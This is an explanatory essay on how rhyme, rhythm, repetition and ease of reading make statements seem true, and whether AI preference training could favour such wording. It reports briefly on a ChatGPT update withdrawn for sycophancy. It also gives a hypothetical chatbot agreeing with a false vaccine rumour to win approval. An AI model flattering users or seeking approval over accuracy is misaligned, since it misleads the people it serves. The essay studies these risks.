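# Rhyme, Rhythm and Fluency as Means of AI Persuasion

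## How people judge whether a statement is true

"Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies" both claim that shared trouble brings opponents together, but only the first rhymes. The sayings have the same content, meaning the claims, reasons and evidence a text puts forward, but differ in form, meaning how a text words its content, how it sounds and how it looks. In *The Keats heuristic*, the psychologists McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) showed each student 30 sayings, each in either a rhyming or a non-rhyming version, and found that students rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. Later researchers have found similar effects for clear print, familiar accents and other features that, like rhyme, have no bearing on whether a statement is true. These findings matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems now write a great deal of what people read, and developers train many of those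 systems on readers' reactions.

Sayings suit this kind of research partly because they are hard to check. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask what would have to happen for "woes unite foes" to be true. The saying doesn't specify whether the enemies must become friends or only pause their fighting. A reader who cannot settle that has to judge the saying on some other basis.

Several features of form come up often in this field. A rhyme repeats a stressed vowel and the sounds that follow it in two or more words, as in "woes" and "foes". Meter is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables, as in "You can lead a horse to water, but you can't make him drink". Rhythm is a broader term for any pattern of stress and pause that a listener can feel, in prose or verse. A rhetorical figure is a recognisable arrangement or use of words that a writer chooses for its effect. One example is parallelism,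 the repetition of a grammatical pattern, as in "A penny saved is a penny earned".

Form and content can't always be separated cleanly. Metaphor is a rhetorical figure, like rhyme, but removing the metaphor from "Oppression is the mother of liberty" may change the claim. Even replacing "foes" with "enemies" changes more than the rhyme, since "enemies" is longer and less old-fashioned. Any experiment on form has to account for these other changes.

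### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read or understand something. Schwarz's (2018) review chapter, *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, separates two main kinds. Perceptual fluency is the ease of taking in the sight or sound of a text, which depends on things such as the contrast between print and background, the typeface, the handwriting or the speaker's accent. Black letters on a white road sign are easier to read than pale grey ones. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what a text means, which depends on how complex the message is, whether it fits its context and how much the reader already knows. "Take one tablet with breakfast" is easier to grasp than "Administer one dose concurrently with the morning meal", even in identical print.

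Repetition raises both kinds of fluency, since a sentence is easier to read and to understand the second time. Different causes of fluency produce much the same feeling. A text can feel difficult because its argument is muddled, the room is dark or the reader is tired, and the reader notices the difficulty more readily than its cause. This can lead to misattribution, in which people treat a feeling caused by one thing, such as a typeface, as information about another, such as whether a statement is true.

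### Five criteria for truth

According to Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, people mostly judge whether a claim is true by one or more of five criteria. They can apply each criterion analytically, by looking for relevant information, which takes time and effort, or intuitively, by going by how easily they process the claim or the thoughts around it. This intuitive approach is one possible reason that ease affects judgments of truth.

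| Criterion | Analytic check | Intuitive check |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: do others believe it? | Find a survey, or ask people | Does it feel familiar? |
| Compatibility: does it fit what I know? | Recall what one knows and compare | Does it go down without a stumble? |
| Coherence: do the parts fit together? | Look for contradictions | Does the story flow? |
| Evidence: is there much support? | Search research, news reports or memory | Do examples come to mind easily? |
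| Source: is the speaker credible? | Look into expertise and competing interests | Does the speaker seem familiar? |

Experiments have found people using the intuitive check for every criterion in the table. For consensus, Schwarz describes a study in which participants watched a group discussion and then estimated what percentage of people shared an opinion voiced in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%. Those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72%, which is a reasonable increase. But those who heard one speaker say it three times estimated 67%, even though the repetition was no evidence that more people agreed.

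A well-known demonstration of compatibility is the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that the ark was Noah's, because Moses sounds right in a question about the Bible. In a 2008 experiment that the chapter reports, Song and Schwarz warned participants that some questions might be faulty and varied only the typeface. When it was easy to read, 88% missed the error, compared with 52% when it was difficult.

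Coherence affects how people judge testimony in court. Schwarz and colleagues recount experiments by Pennington and Hastie in which volunteers read transcripts of legal cases and gave verdicts. Some volunteers read the evidence sorted by topic, with everything about motive in one block, and others read it as each witness's story. Those who read the stories tended to believe the witnesses more. This comes close to a pure test of form, because only the arrangement of the evidence differed.

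In a study of how people weigh evidence, participants read about the outcome of a historic battle in Nepal and then listed either two or ten ways it could have gone differently. Those who listed ten thought a different outcome less likely, apparently because they found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the case was weak. The source of a statement also affects how true it seems. American listeners rated trivia statements as truer when native speakers read them out than when speakers with a foreign accent did.

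The intuitive checks have some basis. As Schwarz points out, familiar, coherent and well-supported claims really are easier to process, so ease carries some information about all five criteria. It misleads people when it comes from something else, such as the print or the phrasing. People rely on ease more when they are short of time or motivation, and difficulty tends to make them start checking. Smooth wording could therefore work in two ways, by making a claim feel right and by removing the difficulty that would have prompted a check. The Moses result fits the second way particularly well, since the participants already had the knowledge they needed.

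These experiments are limited because participants had little at stake in details about the ark or an old battle in Nepal. When people do have a stake, content and source can matter much more than fluency. Schwarz and colleagues note that messages from the other side of a political debate rarely change partisans' minds, because they fail most of the five tests.

### Language models and preference training

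A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a piece of text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which makes it good at continuing text but not at responding to people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a model at this stage, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

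Part of that further training is preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or a model of their choices, rate higher. In the classic method, developers first show the model many examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply at all. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the next step, in which a person sees two candidate answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts what people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

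People often recognise a good answer without being able to define one, so it is a great advantage that nobody in this process has to write a definition. But anything that sways people's choices, including wording, can also affect the score. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. He contrasts an early model's advice on sleep, a single plain sentence, with a typical modern reply, which has headings, numbered steps and a catchy rule at the end. The modern reply also contains more advice, and a person choosing between the two gives a single verdict on style and content together.

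Preference training is only one part of building a modern assistant. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result, so pleasing wording does not make a wrong answer pass.

A developer could optimize a system for several kinds of human reaction, which are easily confused. Approval means that people like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a direct measure of it, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An April 2025 update added these ratings to the training signals, along with other changes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Engagement means that people keep using the system, and it can be measured by how long they stay and how often they return. OpenAI mentions looking at "usage patterns" when it tests a new version on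 a small group of users, which is different from training the model on those patterns.

Persuasion changes what people believe or how strongly they believe it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines persuasion and manipulation together, as significant shifts in opinion that an AI model causes through dialogue, especially by opaque or unfair means. Its definition also includes shifts in the opinions of other AI models, but this section covers only people's beliefs.

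Suppose a man asks a chatbot to confirm a false rumour about a vaccine. If the chatbot agrees, it may win his approval without changing his belief. An unfinished anecdote might keep him in the conversation without winning his approval or changing his belief. A blunt correction could change his mind but earn a thumbs-down. Evidence that training raises approval therefore does not by itself show that it makes a chatbot more persuasive, though it could do both if pleasant wording also makes claims easier to believe.

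In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, that finding does not separate the effect of the facts and arguments from the effect of how they were worded.

### Two ways to state the size of an effect

Researchers in this field mostly report how large an effect is with one of two numbers. The standardized difference, written *d*, suits ratings on a scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Suppose readers rate a rhyming saying at 6.0 out of 9 for accuracy and a plain version at 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in each group. Then

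*d* = (6.0 − 5.5) / 2.0 = 0.25.

The rhyme raised ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the rhyming version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the plain one about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but it also makes *d* depend on how much readers' ratings vary. The same half-point difference would give a *d* of 0.5 if readers agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 1.0.

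The odds ratio suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a reader accepts a statement as true. The odds of an outcome are the share of people with that outcome divided by the share without it. In the Moses experiment, the odds of missing the error were 88/12, or about 7.3, in the easy typeface and 52/48, or about 1.1, in the difficult one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 6.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the typeface made no difference.

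Odds ratios are easy to misread. Readers of the easy typeface were only 1.7 times as likely to miss the error (88% against 52%), even though the odds ratio is 6.8. For a smaller effect, if 60% of readers accept a claim in one wording and 55% accept it in another, the odds are 1.50 and 1.22 and the odds ratio is about 1.23. Neither *d* nor the odds ratio shows how certain a result is, because a very small study can produce a large value of either by luck.

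### The question in testable form

With the claims held constant, does the wording an AI system chooses change what people believe, and does training push it towards such wording?

To test the first half, a researcher could have a system write up one set of claims in two styles, randomly assign readers to one style, and compare their beliefs afterwards. The claims need to be the same in both versions, because a more persuasive text may simply contain more or better facts. Including false claims would also help show whether a style makes readers more willing to accept any claim or better at telling true statements from false ones (discernment).

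The second half is about the system rather than its readers. A researcher could compare a model's writing before and after preference training, or give a reward model two answers with the same claims but different wording and see which scores higher.

Whether wording changes beliefs and whether training favours persuasive wording are separate questions that could easily have different answers. If wording changes beliefs but training does not favour the persuasive kind, the danger comes mainly from people who deliberately ask for it. If training favours a style that does not affect beliefs, the result may be tiresome to read but otherwise harmless. An AI system would come to persuade people through form without anyone intending it only if both answers are yes.

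## Experiments on rhyming and patterned sayings

### The 1999 study

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh took their sayings from a Penguin dictionary of aphorisms and an Oxford dictionary of proverbs. They picked 50 rhyming sayings that neither of them had heard before and that described human behaviour or gave advice about it. They then wrote two non-rhyming versions of each by swapping one of the rhyming words for a synonym. "Woes unite foes", for instance, became "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes". Twenty students checked the sayings, and the researchers kept the 30 that none of the students remembered hearing and whose three versions all of them thought meant the same.

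Sixty other students at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, all native English speakers, did the main task. Each received one of three lists containing one version of each of the 30 sayings, ten in rhyming form and ten in each of the plain forms. A saying that rhymed on one list was plain on the other two. The instructions presented the task as part of a study of the psychological theories in English aphorisms. Students gave each saying two scores from 1 to 9, for how easily they understood it and how accurately it described human behaviour.

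| Average rating, 1 to 9 | Rhyming original | First rhyming word replaced | Second rhyming word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.38 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 7.06 | 6.83 | 7.11 |

On average, the rhyming sayings scored about 1.1 points higher for accuracy than the plain versions. Ease of understanding did not differ reliably, and one of the plain versions scored slightly higher on it than the rhyming sayings. Trouble understanding the plain versions is therefore unlikely to explain why students rated them less accurate.

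After the ratings, the researchers asked each student whether rhyming aphorisms describe human behaviour more accurately than ones that don't rhyme. All 60 answered no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

The size of the effect is uncertain because McGlone and Tofighbakhsh report no standard deviations, which are needed to calculate *d* from their averages. If the standard deviation was 2 points, *d* would be about 0.57, a medium effect; at 3 points, it would be about 0.38.

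The statistical tests are also less clear-cut than the averages. Researchers who study reactions to words usually test whether a result would probably hold for other people and, separately, whether it would hold for other words. The difference between the rhyming and plain versions easily passes the first test. On the second, the paper reports a test statistic of 3.91 as significant at the usual 5% level, but the cut-off for a test of this size is about 4.01, so the result narrowly misses it. A broader test for any difference among the three versions passes both tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the result would hold for other students reading these 30 sayings than that it would hold for other sayings.

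Popular accounts have described the effect as both tiny and large. Jess Love, in The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, calls it "about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable". That description fits the borderline test better than the gap of 1.1 points on a 9-point scale. The science news site SciTechDaily repeats the widely quoted claim that rhyme makes sayings seem 22% more accurate. The figure seems to come from dividing 6.38 by 5.24, the average for the two plain versions. But such a percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same students had given equivalent answers on a scale from 0 to 8, the figure would have been 27%.

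### The Keats heuristic

The students gave rhyming sayings higher ratings, although none of them believed that rhyme made a saying more accurate. To explain this, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that people sometimes judge whether a message is true by how beautiful it is. They named this the Keats heuristic, after the words "beauty is truth, truth beauty" in John Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn".

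The proposal builds on work by the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken, who argued that people rely on simple rules when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine a message. Two such rules are that reputable sources tend to be right and that familiar sayings tend to be true. Neither rule helps people judge an unfamiliar, anonymous saying, so its sound is one of the few cues they have.

Friedrich Nietzsche made a similar observation a century earlier. He traced poetry to a belief that rhythm and rhyme carried prayers closer to the gods, and he thought that "the wisest among us are still occasionally fooled by rhythm".

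McGlone and Tofighbakhsh also apply the idea to the trial of O.J. Simpson, the former football player accused of murder. His lawyer Johnnie Cochran told the jury, "If the gloves don't fit, you must acquit". Journalists mostly credited the rhyme with making the line easy to remember. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh argue that it also made the line more convincing when the jury heard it, and hid a weak inference, since the jury had to consider all the evidence and not only the gloves. They may be right, but the trial only illustrates the heuristic and is not evidence for it, because no jury heard an unrhymed version.

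The students in the 1999 experiment rated accuracy and ease of understanding, but nobody asked them whether they found the rhyming versions more beautiful. The explanation depends on this, because people can't treat their enjoyment of rhyme as a sign of truth if they don't enjoy it.

Evidence that people enjoy rhyme is mixed. *Aesthetic Appeal, Rhyme, and their influence on Memorability* (Jambrovic, 2025) describes an experiment in which 26 people listened to a synthetic voice reading four-line stanzas of invented words and rated the beauty of each stanza on a 6-point scale. Rhyming stanzas averaged 3.25 and non-rhyming ones 3.19, a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations. Listeners later recognised 80% of the rhyming stanzas and 67% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

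Unlike Jambrovic's study, an earlier experiment by Obermeier and colleagues found an effect on liking. They used poems in real and invented words, and removed the rhyme, the meter or both. According to *Language play facilitates language learning*, rhyme and meter each made people like the poems more and respond with stronger emotion. Rhyme also made listeners feel more positive, especially when the words were invented, so the invented words probably don't explain Jambrovic's null result. The synthetic voice or the small sample might. Jambrovic doubts that more listeners would have changed the ratings, because the two averages were so close. But with only 26 people, the averages could be close by chance even if a modest preference exists.

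Neither experiment had readers judge whether the sayings were true. A direct test of the Keats heuristic would have the same readers, or matched groups, rate the same sayings for beauty and accuracy. If rhyme raised accuracy ratings even for sayings it did not make more beautiful, the heuristic would not explain the increase.

### A caution to ignore the poetry

If readers confuse a saying's form with its meaning because they don't notice the difference, pointing it out should help. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested this in a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). People again rated the accuracy of unfamiliar sayings, either in their original wording or with a synonym replacing a rhyming word. The researchers cautioned some of them to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

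People again judged rhyming originals such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be more accurate than versions such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". According to the abstract, this advantage was smaller, but not gone, among those who received the caution. The abstract gives no group averages. According to a student blog post, Colby College's *Finding Reason in Rhyme, Nearly Every Time*, the cautioned group rated the rhyming sayings markedly lower than the other group did. The study had 100 participants, not many more than the first, according to a summary for marketers, Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*.

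This suggests that people can partly separate form from content when asked to. If so, the effect depends more on attention than on fixed belief, which is consistent with the 60 students' denial that rhyme had anything to do with accuracy. But the caution also told participants what the researchers were interested in. Some may have rated the rhyming sayings lower to show that they had listened, even though they found them just as convincing. Ratings alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

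The 2000 paper also proposes that rhyme, like repetition, makes a saying easier to process, and that people mistake this ease for conviction. This explanation overlaps with the one based on beauty, because people often like what they find easy, but their predictions sometimes differ. Only the explanation based on ease predicts that an ugly line should be more convincing when it is very easy to read.

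### Advertising slogans

Advertising slogans are closer to everyday persuasion than sayings about human nature, which few people act on. *Rhyme As Reason in Commercial and Social Advertising* (Filkukova and Klempe, 2013) compared rhyming and non-rhyming slogans for products and social causes. According to SciTechDaily's summary, people rated the rhyming slogans as more likeable, original, memorable, persuasive and trustworthy, and better suited to a campaign.

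Only the last two of these six measures relate closely to belief, and summaries of the study conflict on trustworthiness. Some report no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and plain slogans when the questionnaire dealt with the slogans' content. The study is therefore good evidence that rhyme makes a slogan more attractive, but weaker evidence that it makes its claim more believable.

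Rhyme also made less difference to slogans for social causes. According to a student blog at Colby College, this is because people already hold opinions on social issues and so rely less on the wording. This would fit the view that form matters most when people have little else to judge by. But social and commercial slogans also differ in other ways, including how much people trust whoever is behind them.

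Later slogan research has mostly looked at figures other than rhyme. In *Rhetorical Devices in Advertising Slogans*, Vladimirova, Kaktrandjiev and Dimitrov (2025) collected 815 slogans from Bulgarian media and found at least one rhetorical figure in 63% of them. Metaphor was the most common, at 45%, while about 1% used rhyme. They then asked 300 people to rate three real slogans and a plainer rewording of each on scales from 1 to 7.

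| Original slogan | Plainer version | Persuasiveness, original | Persuasiveness, plainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water from the heart of the Rhodope | Water from the Rhodope | 5.61 | 3.35 |
| Credit on the spot | Credit immediately | 5.03 | 4.03 |
| The washing machine lives longer with Calgon | The washing machine works longer with Calgon | 5.70 | 3.66 |

Gaps of one to two points on a 7-point scale are very large for a change of a few words, and the design probably inflated them. People saw both versions of each slogan, so the comparison was obvious. The originals were real campaign slogans, which many respondents may already have known. The rewording can also change the claim, since water from the heart of the Rhodope mountains has a more specific origin than water from somewhere in the range. The study tested only three pairs of slogans, and none of them rhymed, so it adds little to the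 evidence on rhyme.

In one of its comparisons, respondents rated "Credit on the spot" a full point more persuasive than "Credit immediately", even though they found it slightly harder to understand (5.08 against 5.49).

Hodges, Estes and Warren (2024), in *Intel Inside*, studied more than 800 real brand slogans. About 1,000 students and online workers rated how much they liked a selection of them and later took a surprise memory test. The features that made slogans more likable tended to make them harder to remember. According to Bayes Business School's *New study reveals best words for brand slogans*, people liked slogans better when they were short, left out the brand name, and used common or abstract words, but remembered them better when they were longer, included the brand name, and used rarer or more concrete words. Neither measure tests belief, but the result is a reason to treat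 a slogan's popularity, memorability and credibility separately. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythm is more than just an aesthetic experience*, ran four experiments on whether rhyme affects how well people remember words and how well they expect to remember them. These experiments also concern memory rather than belief in a claim.

### Sentences in an A-B-B-A pattern

If the Keats heuristic is right, it should apply to any pleasing arrangement of words, not only to rhyme. In *Beauty and truth, truth and beauty* (2022), Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues tested it on antimetabole, a figure that repeats words in reverse order, as in "all for one and one for all." Antimetabole doesn't depend on rhyme, so the test also helps show whether matching sounds have a special effect.

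The researchers compared such sentences with paraphrases that broke the pattern. For example, "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get" became "Success is getting what you wish. Happiness is wanting what you receive". Across four experiments, 797 people judged how accurate the statements were. The table gives the average ratings, their standard deviations in brackets, and *d* calculated from them.

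| Experiment | A-B-B-A version | Paraphrase | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 (2.21) | 6.08 (2.21) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 5.04 (1.66) | 5.00 (1.63) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4.76 (1.65) | 4.69 (1.65) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4.85 (1.83) | 4.71 (1.82) | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The patterned version was rated higher on average in every experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the second. The difference was always less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a patterned sentence would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a paraphrase only about 52 or 53 times in 100, even in the experiment with the largest difference. Differences this small can still be statistically significant when researchers collect many ratings, because significance only means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

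Even allowing for different rating scales, these gaps are far smaller than the 1.1 points that McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found for rhyme. Rhyme may be the stronger device, since readers notice it at once, even in silent reading, while a reversed word order is easier to miss. But significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate effects, because with few participants only a large gap counts as significant, and chance often makes a gap look larger than it is. A larger study of rhyme might find a gap much closer to the one for antimetabole.

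Part of the small gap in accuracy ratings could come from awkward wording in the paraphrases. For example, English speakers usually wish *for* things, so "getting what you wish" sounds slightly off. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues prefer to explain the gap by how easy the patterned sentences are to process, because people judged them faster, and the difference in speed partly accounted for the difference in ratings.

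### The replication record

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either the 1999 or the 2000 study, one that repeats the original procedure with the original materials and new participants. Direct replication is the simplest way to check whether a result was a fluke. This is a serious gap for an effect that textbooks, blogs and marketing guides mention so often.

*Rhyme as reason*, by Blohm, Dera and Willems, compared 48 rhyming couplets from Dutch verse with versions in which a synonym replaced the first rhyme word. For example, "wat niemand kan weten, kan ik niet meten" ("I cannot measure what nobody can know") loses its rhyme when "weten" becomes "kennen", another Dutch verb for knowing. Fifty-four people read each couplet in one version or the other and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. Readers rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful, and chance alone would produce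 a difference that large about 2 times in 100. They did not read rhyming couplets reliably faster in general.

This result, from another language and different materials, supports the idea that rhyme affects how people judge content. But Blohm and colleagues asked about meaningfulness, and a reader can find a couplet from a love poem meaningful without believing it or even taking it as a factual claim.

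Radboud University's project description, *Empirical foundations of poetic rhyme*, describes "considerable evidential gaps" in what is known about rhyme. Research on concrete wording shows how to fill one of them. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons re-examined a 2010 finding that people judge trivia statements truer when the wording is concrete. They designed two large replications and committed to the plan before collecting any data, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. The 1999 paper lists all 30 sayings with both plain versions, so other researchers could easily replicate its rhyme experiment in the same way.

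### Objections to the designs

The sample of 60 students at one American college was small and unrepresentative, but each student rated 30 sayings, which produced 1,800 accuracy ratings, 600 of them for rhyming versions. Each student rated both rhyming and non-rhyming sayings, so it matters little that some people give higher marks overall than others. The small number of sayings is a greater weakness. Only 20 students rated any one version of a saying, and the test across sayings was borderline, so a few unusually good rhymes or unusually bad synonyms could have had a large influence on the average. Adding more sayings, rather than more students, would solve this problem.

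Another objection is that the sayings are too vague to be true or false, so a reader who gives one a high score has not made a mistake. Some are instructions, such as "Children and fools must not play with sharp tools", and a student who gave that one an 8 for accuracy may have meant that it was good advice. This doesn't matter for the basic finding. "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies" mean much the same thing, so they should get about the same score even if nobody can say what the right score is. But with sayings this vague, the finding doesn't show that rhyme can make people accept a claim they know to be false, or that it makes them worse at telling true claims from false ones. Rhyme may also have the most influence on vague sayings, because readers have no facts to judge them by.

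The synonyms are open to more serious criticism. Some change the meaning. One plain version turns "Variety prevents satiety" into "Variety prevents complacency", which is a different claim, since satiety is the state of having had enough. Others are bad English. "Great spenders are bad lenders" becomes "Great spenders are bad loaners", and "Fear encourages a sharp ear" becomes "Fear encourages sharp listening". Students may have marked such versions down for being clumsy. A longer synonym such as "enemies" can also spoil the rhythm.

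McGlone and Tofighbakhsh took several steps against this. All twenty students in the first check thought that the versions meant the same, and the sixty in the main study found them equally easy to understand. Each saying also had two plain versions with different words replaced, and both kinds averaged more than a point below the original, so one poor choice of synonym could not explain the difference. Telling people to concentrate on meaning also shrank the gap. If the plain versions had scored lower because they made weaker claims, that instruction should have left the gap as it was or widened it. The plain versions may still have scored lower because they were clumsy, since people can understand an awkward sentence and still dislike it. Researchers could test this by asking a separate group how natural each version sounds and then comparing only the versions that sound equally natural.

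Finally, readers might sensibly trust rhymes because many old proverbs rhyme, and they may suppose that a proverb would not have lasted unless it held some truth. Familiar sayings do seem to benefit from their reputation. In an unpublished study that McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cite, students judged "Opposites attract" to be more accurate than a wordier equivalent about people with divergent interests and personalities. The 1999 study avoided this problem by using unfamiliar sayings, as Love points out in The American Scholar.

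This is only a partial answer, because a saying can sound like a proverb to someone who has never heard it. A few of the 30 are also close to famous lines. "Ninety percent of inspiration is perspiration" resembles a remark usually attributed to Thomas Edison, and a student might find it vaguely familiar without remembering its source. However, the instructions described all the sayings as English aphorisms, which gave students some reason to think the plain versions were traditional too. All 60 students also denied that rhyming sayings are more accurate, which would be surprising if they were deliberately using rhyme as a sign of old wisdom, though they could still have been using it without realising.

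Slogans are a better test of this objection because few people mistake them for old sayings. Filkukova and Klempe found that rhyme made slogans more persuasive, so the apparent age of a saying probably doesn't fully explain the effect. But people may have found the rhyming slogans more persuasive only in the sense that they expected them to sell the product. Accounts of the study disagree on whether rhyme also made people believe the claims more.

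## How ease of reading is taken for truth

The experiments on rhyme do not show how the sound of a sentence could change what a reader believes. The most common explanation is misattribution, and most of the evidence for it comes from studies of features that researchers can control more easily than rhyme, such as print colour or how often a reader has seen a sentence.

### From ease to belief

Suppose that someone who knows little about South America reads "Osorno is a city in Chile" in dark blue letters on a white background. According to the misattribution account, the print could affect the reader's judgment in five steps:

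1. A feature of the text makes it easy to process. Here, the dark print lets the reader identify the letters quickly.
2. The reader feels this ease, usually without paying it any attention.
3. The reader does not know what caused it. It could come from the print, from having heard of Osorno before, or from how well the name fits a Spanish-speaking country.
4. The question at hand suggests what the ease means. A reader who is wondering whether the sentence is true takes it as a sign of truth.
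5. The reader becomes a little more willing to accept the sentence.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder, in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, compare the feeling of ease to hunger, which people notice even though they cannot sense their blood sugar. Because the feeling doesn't reveal its cause, people can mistake one cause for another. In experiments Schwarz describes, people wrongly "recognised" new words that appeared very clearly on a screen. They also thought that words they had seen before looked clearer, or stayed on the screen longer, than they did.

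In a 1987 experiment by Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt, people looked at two grey shapes, one of which they had seen earlier. The researchers asked some participants which shape they liked better, others which was brighter, and others which was darker. All three groups tended to choose the shape they had seen before. That shape can't have looked both brighter and darker, so people were probably using the same feeling to answer whatever question they got.

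The broader theory behind this account, feelings-as-information, assumes that people treat a feeling much like any other evidence. They give it more weight when it seems relevant, and less when they have better evidence and time to consider it.

If that is right, people should ignore the ease once they know that something irrelevant caused it. A reader who realises that the dark print made the sentence easy to read has no reason to treat the ease as information about Chile. Unkelbach and Greifeneder consider a 1991 experiment on memory probably the most direct test of this idea. Participants recalled either six or twelve examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour and then judged how assertive they were. Six examples come to mind easily, but twelve are hard to find, and people normally take the difficulty to mean that they don't often behave that way. When the researchers told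 participants that background music was affecting how easily they remembered, the difficulty no longer influenced their judgments. Conversely, according to Schwarz, people give ease more weight when a task feels easy despite music they believe is distracting.

This experiment was about people's views of themselves, so it supports the general principle better than its application to truth. The closest equivalent in the research on rhyme is McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's caution to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The caution reduced the effect of rhyme but did not remove it.

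### Repetition

Researchers have studied repetition more than any other source of ease. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate their confidence in 60 statements at each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947". Some statements reappeared in later sessions, and people became more confident in these each time, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

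Mentioning a topic can make a later claim about it more believable. Begg, Armour and Kerr found in 1985 that people who had come across the phrase "a hen's body temperature" were later more likely to accept a specific claim about that temperature. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

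*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of this research. It combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at *g* = 0.37 (uncertainty range 0.30 to 0.44). The measure *g* is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 times in 100.

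An earlier meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, put the difference between repeated and new statements at around 0.5. The new estimate is lower partly because it allows for missing results. Small studies report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that researchers have often left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. Ye and colleagues measured how much the reported effects grow as studies become less precise, and used this to estimate what a very precise study would find.

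The effect also held up in *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), for which Henderson, Simons and Barr had a journal review their plan before they collected the data, leaving little room for selective reporting. They tested people immediately, a day, a week or a month after the first reading, and analysed the results of 567 participants. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones at all four delays.

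The effect varies a lot around this average. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.41 for standard statements, mostly trivia, but only 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest that the look of social media posts may make readers wary, and that researchers choose trivia people are unlikely to know is true or false, but don't always choose headlines this way. If either explanation is right, the usual laboratory estimate is too high for much of what people read.

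Repetition had a similar effect on true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33), and the difference was not statistically reliable. So repetition mostly makes people more willing to accept statements in general, without helping them tell true from false. Repeating the meaning in different words worked at least as well as repeating the exact sentence, though only 16 of the analysis's 366 results come from such tests. A writer or chatbot could therefore make a claim more credible by restating it in different words.

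### Print and photographs

Repetition doesn't test the effect of ease of reading alone, because a reader who has met a claim before has also had a chance to think about it. Varying the print contrast isolates that effect better. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as the one about Osorno in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the same statement true when it was easy to read.

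The effect was small, with a *d* of about 0.13, meaning the easier version would get the higher rating about 54 times in 100. In later studies, Parks and Toth reported an effect of about 0.12 in 2006, while Unkelbach found effects of more than 1 in 2007. But Unkelbach had first trained the participants to use contrast as a clue to truth, so his figures don't show how much contrast affects people without that training.

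Photographs can also make a statement easier to process without providing evidence for it. In a 2012 study by Newman and colleagues, some people judged whether the singer Nick Cave was alive and others judged whether he was dead. A portrait of him made people more likely to agree with either statement, though it can't have been good evidence for both. Probably the portrait made Cave easier to imagine, and people took this ease as support for whichever claim they were reading.

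### The Moses question in two typefaces

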